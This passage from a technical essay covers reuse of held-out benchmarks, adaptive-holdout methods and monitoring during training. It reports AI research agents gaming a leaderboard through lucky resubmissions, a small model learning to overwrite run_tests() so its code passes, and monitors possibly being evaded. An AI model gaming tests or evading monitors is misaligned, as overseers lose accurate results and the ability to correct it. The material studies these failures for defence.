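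Retraining on fresh outputs can still be useful. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of retraining. In each round, a gold model compared the policy's newest answers, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and a policy trained against that reward model. In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below zero as the policy moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive, even when the reward model learned only from the newest comparisons. The gold model's labels also measured overall quality, which the reward model was meant to predict, so the retraining did not have the mismatch that caused most of the harm in the ECG study.

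Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. Much of that advantage probably came from more data, because a mixture of old and new comparisons no larger than the newest set did only slightly better than the newest set alone. This is weaker support for keeping old examples than the GoEmotions result, where the kind of example mattered more than the number.

Developers of rubric training face a similar choice about criteria that every answer now meets. Such a criterion no longer affects which answers a policy learns to prefer, so *EvoRubric* (2026) removes it. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a system that can instead make a criterion dormant, keeping it only for monitoring. Monitoring makes it easier to notice if an old failure returns after the policy or prompts change. But it still requires a judge that can detect the failure, and the developer can test that judge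 only on stored examples.

Stored failures are also limited because they come from earlier policies. A format verifier may reject every stored answer with a missing box but accept an answer with two boxes, which earlier policies never wrote. In the engine task, the feasibility verifier's A_own on one generator's outputs was 0.965 for ordinary requirements but 0.821 for requirements outside the usual range. Developers therefore need to add new kinds of failure as they find them. They also need to keep some examples out of retraining, as Cieślak and Łubiński did when they tested the retrained verifiers on recordings from other patients.

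## Held-out benchmarks for automated researchers, and how often a check can be reused

Examples that a developer keeps out of retraining still lose some of their value each time the developer acts on the results. How much they lose depends on how the developer uses the scores. Reporting a score reveals the least about the check, choosing among several models by their scores reveals more, and training a model on the scores reveals the most.

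The information a check passes to a model can be counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Scoring a finished model once and publishing the score passes no information to that model. Choosing the best of 150 models passes at most log₂ 150, or about 7.2 bits, because the choice has only 150 possible outcomes. A monitor that gives a yes-or-no verdict on 256 answers in each of 200 training steps passes up to 51,200 bits.

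*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a limit on how much reusing a test set can raise the risk of a wrong conclusion. Suppose a conclusion from the test set would be wrong with probability at most β if the analyst had never looked at the set. If everything the analyst has already learned from it fits into b bits, the probability is at most 2ᵇβ, because the analyst could have learned only 2ᵇ different things, and the conclusion that follows from each is wrong with probability at most β.

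With 10,000 independent test questions, for example, the chance that a given model's score is off by more than 3 percentage points is at most 2 exp(−2 × 0.03² × 10,000), or about 3 in 100 million. This upper bound rises to just under 1 in 200,000 after a choice among 150 models, and to about 3% after 20 bits. After 25 bits it exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything, although the score may still be accurate.

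### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to find training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in small open models. The ten behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and susceptibility to prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes).

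For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores, which also went onto a leaderboard that all five could see. The agents proposed between 44 and 221 methods per behaviour. Chen and colleagues gave the benchmarks three roles:

- Three to five hill-climbing benchmarks supplied the score that the agents tried to raise.
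- One held-out benchmark tested whether the improvement carried over. The agents never saw it or learned its name.
- Three capability benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, served to reject methods that damaged the model.

On each hill-climbing benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

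so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has achieved half. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods reached between 26% for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking.

Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They required correct labels, responses that showed the behaviour in question rather than a misunderstanding of the task, and an evaluation that finished in about 30 minutes. Reading 25 examples will reveal a badly flawed benchmark but often miss more moderate flaws. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 25 contains no wrong label 28% of the time.

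Any two benchmarks for the same behaviour also had to differ in at least one of four ways: subject area, how the data were produced, scoring, or form of interaction. Two benchmarks could therefore share a scorer and still count as distinct.

The capability check was also lenient. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points with 200 to 300 questions. All ten reported methods passed, although their instruction-following scores all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues therefore say the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

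### How far the held-out benchmarks differed

Each held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the hill-climbing set, but in a different domain or new scenarios. For eight of the ten behaviours, the held-out benchmark used a different dataset or a different kind of task. For instance, the agents working on deception raised scores on three parts of the MASK benchmark, and the researchers tested the result on DeceptionBench.

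The test was weaker for the other two behaviours because the held-out benchmark came from the same source as the one the agents optimized. For power seeking, the agents optimized scores on some text-adventure games from a collection called MACHIAVELLI, and the held-out benchmark was other games from the same collection. For privacy, they optimized one part of PrivaCI-Bench, and the held-out benchmark was its section on European data protection law. Any flaw in how MACHIAVELLI labels harmful choices, for example, is probably in both the optimized and the held-out games.

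For all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The agents had therefore found more than tricks for individual test questions. More detailed figures on the gap between optimized and unseen benchmarks come from separate runs, in which the agents had only one benchmark to raise. In one of these they worked on prompt injection:

| Benchmark | Use in this run | Share of possible improvement |
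|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Optimized | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | Unseen | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | Unseen | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | Unseen | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that optimizing a single benchmark does not reliably improve performance generally. The table also suggests that one held-out benchmark is not enough to detect the problem. InjecAgent was the held-out benchmark for prompt injection in the main study, and checking only InjecAgent here would have shown almost no gap.

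They repeated the test on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Each of three teams of eight agents optimized a different benchmark. The median agent's best method achieved 69%, 24% and 79% of the possible improvement on the three. On the benchmarks each team had not seen, the winning method's average change was within 0.03 of zero. They also needed a separate check on harmless requests, because the easiest way to raise two of the scores was to refuse more. On one of those two, methods that failed this check achieved 95% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for those that passed.

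### The best of many candidates

Even if every candidate is equally good, the one with the highest score will look better than it is. Suppose k candidates have the same true quality and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Let M be the largest error. For any positive t,

exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ k exp(t²σ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of k positive terms cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 ln k)/σ. This gives the limit already used for panels of judges:

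E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln k)

The benchmarks in the study averaged about 200 questions. If 150 models would each get 60% of all possible questions right, their scores on 200 questions would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The formula gives an upper limit of 11 points on how far the top score is expected to exceed 60%. The exact value for normal errors is about 9 points, so the top-scoring model would get about 69% on these questions and 60% on new ones. Doubling the number of models would raise the limit by less than a point, so most of the bias comes from the early models.

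This example exaggerates the bias, because all the models answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. If the correlation between their errors is φ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − φ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it. Correlated errors reduce the effective number of judges on a panel, but here they make the comparison between models fairer.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150. Some agents deliberately exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, 26 of which were resubmissions of this kind. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

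The researchers also used the held-out benchmark to select, from the leading methods for each behaviour, the one with the best score for two further tests. One was Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues state that this choice made the held-out benchmark a validation set and left Petri as the real test. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison.

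The other test applied the same methods to larger models, which also improved, but it reused the held-out benchmark. If a method had scored best partly by luck on those questions, some of that luck could carry over to the larger models. Petri also has limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so any blind spot in it would affect both the conversation and the score.

For two behaviours, the researchers also used Petri on methods from lower down the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer:

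| Method's position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that the small models may have been near their limit, or that returns may be steady but look flat on this scale. Luck near the top could also contribute. Four methods for each of two behaviours are too few to tell these explanations apart.

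In a further experiment with the Petri score as the target, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and kept those that improved the model's score. The best method closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent selected methods by their Petri scores, the 65% is weaker evidence than the audits in the main study.

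### Answering only when necessary

A developer can avoid the bias by collecting new test questions for every decision, but that is expensive. The alternative is to release less information about the questions already in use. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure for this called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout. The analyst can study the training set freely but can reach the reserved set only through a program:

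1. The analyst submits a model, and the program computes its average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, the program returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the reserved score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, B.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

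If a model scores 80% on the training set and 79% on the reserved set, the analyst receives the answer 80% and learns only that the two scores are close. Because of the noise, replacing any one reserved example would hardly change the probability of any answer, so the analyst cannot learn enough about individual examples to fit them.

Dwork and colleagues prove that with enough reserved examples, all the answers are probably accurate until the budget, B, runs out. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of B. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the procedure can handle is therefore limited to about the square of the number of reserved examples. The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source and that scores lie between 0 and 1.

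The constants in the proof are too large for ordinary use. To answer 1,000 questions to within 5 percentage points, with a budget of 10 and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires about 70 million reserved examples. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their experiment, with 10,000 examples in each set. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label, all random, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%.

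The simulated analyst kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 500 attributes should pass by chance. The analyst combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on both sets but only 50% on new data.

The size of the error follows from the selection rule. Among normal values more than one standard deviation from zero, the average distance from zero is about 1.53 standard deviations. Adding up 500 such coincidences gives an expected accuracy of Φ(1.53 × √(500/10,000)), or about 63%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each coincidence is tiny, but the analyst used the reserved set to decide on thousands of attributes separately. When the analyst could use the reserved set only through Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared. In a second version with 20 slightly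 informative attributes, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

### Releasing only clear improvements

A competition leaderboard only has to be accurate about the best entry so far. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes reporting a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again. If the margin is 5 points on a 100-point scale, an entrant's score can improve at most about 20 times, however many entries they submit, so the reported scores reveal few bits of information about the held-out data.

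An ordinary leaderboard reveals much more information about the held-out answers. Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which an entrant submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that get more than half right, and combines them by majority vote on each question. After k submissions on n questions, this can inflate the score by an amount proportional to √(k/n), although the entrant has learned nothing about the subject. With the Ladder, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if every entry depends on all earlier feedback from the leaderboard.

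This guarantee covers only the best score, not every entry's score, and it assumes that the examples are independent. With a 5-point margin and 150 entries, the theorem requires about 42,000 questions to keep the error below 10 points with 95% confidence, so it gives no useful bound for a benchmark of 200 questions.

Blum and Hardt therefore also offer a practical version without a formal guarantee. It sets the margin at s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference between the new entry and the previous best, and n is the number of questions. If two models get different results on 20% of 200 questions, the margin is about 3 percentage points. An equally good model would still exceed that margin by luck about 16% of the time, so the method would not have completely stopped the agents' lottery, but each lucky success raises the score the next attempt must beat.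 On 1,785 real entries to a photo-quality competition, the method produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had not overfitted much.

Blum and Hardt think the Ladder may explain why reusing a test set often does little damage. Researchers who only ask whether their new model clearly beats the previous one follow roughly the same rule.

A version of the Ladder that keeps a separate best score for each entrant assumes that nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that with M accounts, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to M. If five agents share their results but each has a separate Ladder, the benchmark would therefore need about five times as many examples, which giving the whole team one Ladder avoids.

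Both procedures protect only against fitting the luck of a particular sample, so neither corrects a judge that overrates invented citations on every question.

### Choosing refinement weights by free R

Crystallographers use free R to choose among refinements that weight the data and the restraints differently. Tickle (2007), in *Experimental determination of optimal root-mean-square deviations of macromolecular bond lengths and angles*, mapped free R for one protein structure against the weights on the diffraction data and the B factors. Free R was lowest, at 0.2071, with a data weight of 0.95 and a B-factor weight of 0.29. A related statistic, based on the probability of the test reflections given the model, was best with weights of 1.40 and 0.17 respectively.

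Free R varies by at most 0.0016 within the contours on this map, so choosing the point with the lowest free R over another point inside them can't make a bad model look good.

The statistics of selection support this defence. Choosing among 16 combinations of weights passes on at most four bits of information about the test set. With 2,000 test reflections, a free R of 0.21 has a standard deviation of about 0.005. If the errors of the 16 results were independent, selection would make the best one look about 0.008 better than it is. But the results are versions of one model tested on the same reflections, so their errors are nearly identical. With a correlation of 0.99, this bias would be about 0.0008. A weight also affects all the atoms together, so adjusting it is a poor way to fit the noise in particular reflections.

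The defence does not cover many separate decisions. A crystallographer who tries 500 water molecules one at a time and keeps each one that lowers free R is doing much the same as Dwork and colleagues' analyst with the random attributes. Each molecule changes free R very little, but the chance improvements add up. Thresholdout's usual guarantee would not apply here either, because neighbouring reflections and those related by symmetry are not independent.

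### Penalizing or filtering flagged answers

Training a model on a check exposes the check far more than using it only for selection. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to solve programming problems. A function called run_tests() tested each program, but the model could replace it by defining its own function with the same name. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this in 0.09% of its answers. It learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end of training, 79% of its answers passed only its own tests. Another 14% were correct but still replaced the tests.

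The researchers then added monitors to flag such cheating and compared two ways of handling flagged answers. The penalty method reduced a flagged answer's reward by the amount given for a correct answer. The filtering method left flagged answers out of the training update, so they were neither rewarded nor punished. The researchers ran each combination of monitor and method three times.

With a monitor that was always right, the penalty kept cheating at about zero and filtering kept it at 0.9%. Both models also programmed better than one trained without the loophole. Filtering may have left some cheating because the monitor flagged only wrong programs that passed their own tests. Correct programs that replaced the tests still earned rewards, which reinforced the behavior.

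The difference was larger with less accurate monitors. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four filtering runs but only one penalty run. One monitor, a language-model judge, caught 85% to 95% of the cheating but also flagged many honest answers. With this judge, the penalty still protected against cheating, while two of the three filtering runs ended in cheating. However, mistakenly penalizing honest answers harmed programming ability slightly more than filtering them out.

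A penalty also has to be large enough. In this experiment a correct answer earned 3 points and proper formatting 0.5. If a monitor catches 90% of cheating and the penalty is 3, cheating earns an average of

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. On hard problems, where most honest attempts fail, training can therefore still favour cheating. The penalty would have to exceed 3.33 to prevent this. With filtering, the cheating that the monitor misses keeps its full 3.5 points, and nothing offsets it.

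Penalizing the behaviour a monitor detects can also hide it instead of removing it, much as Ramachandran restraints can hide a wrongly built chain. In the runs where cheating took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs the answers became unusually long, and the language-model judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few such runs to establish that the model had learned to evade the monitors. The researchers could measure the decline only because they also ran the complete original tests on every answer, and in the runs with the judge those results had no influence on training.
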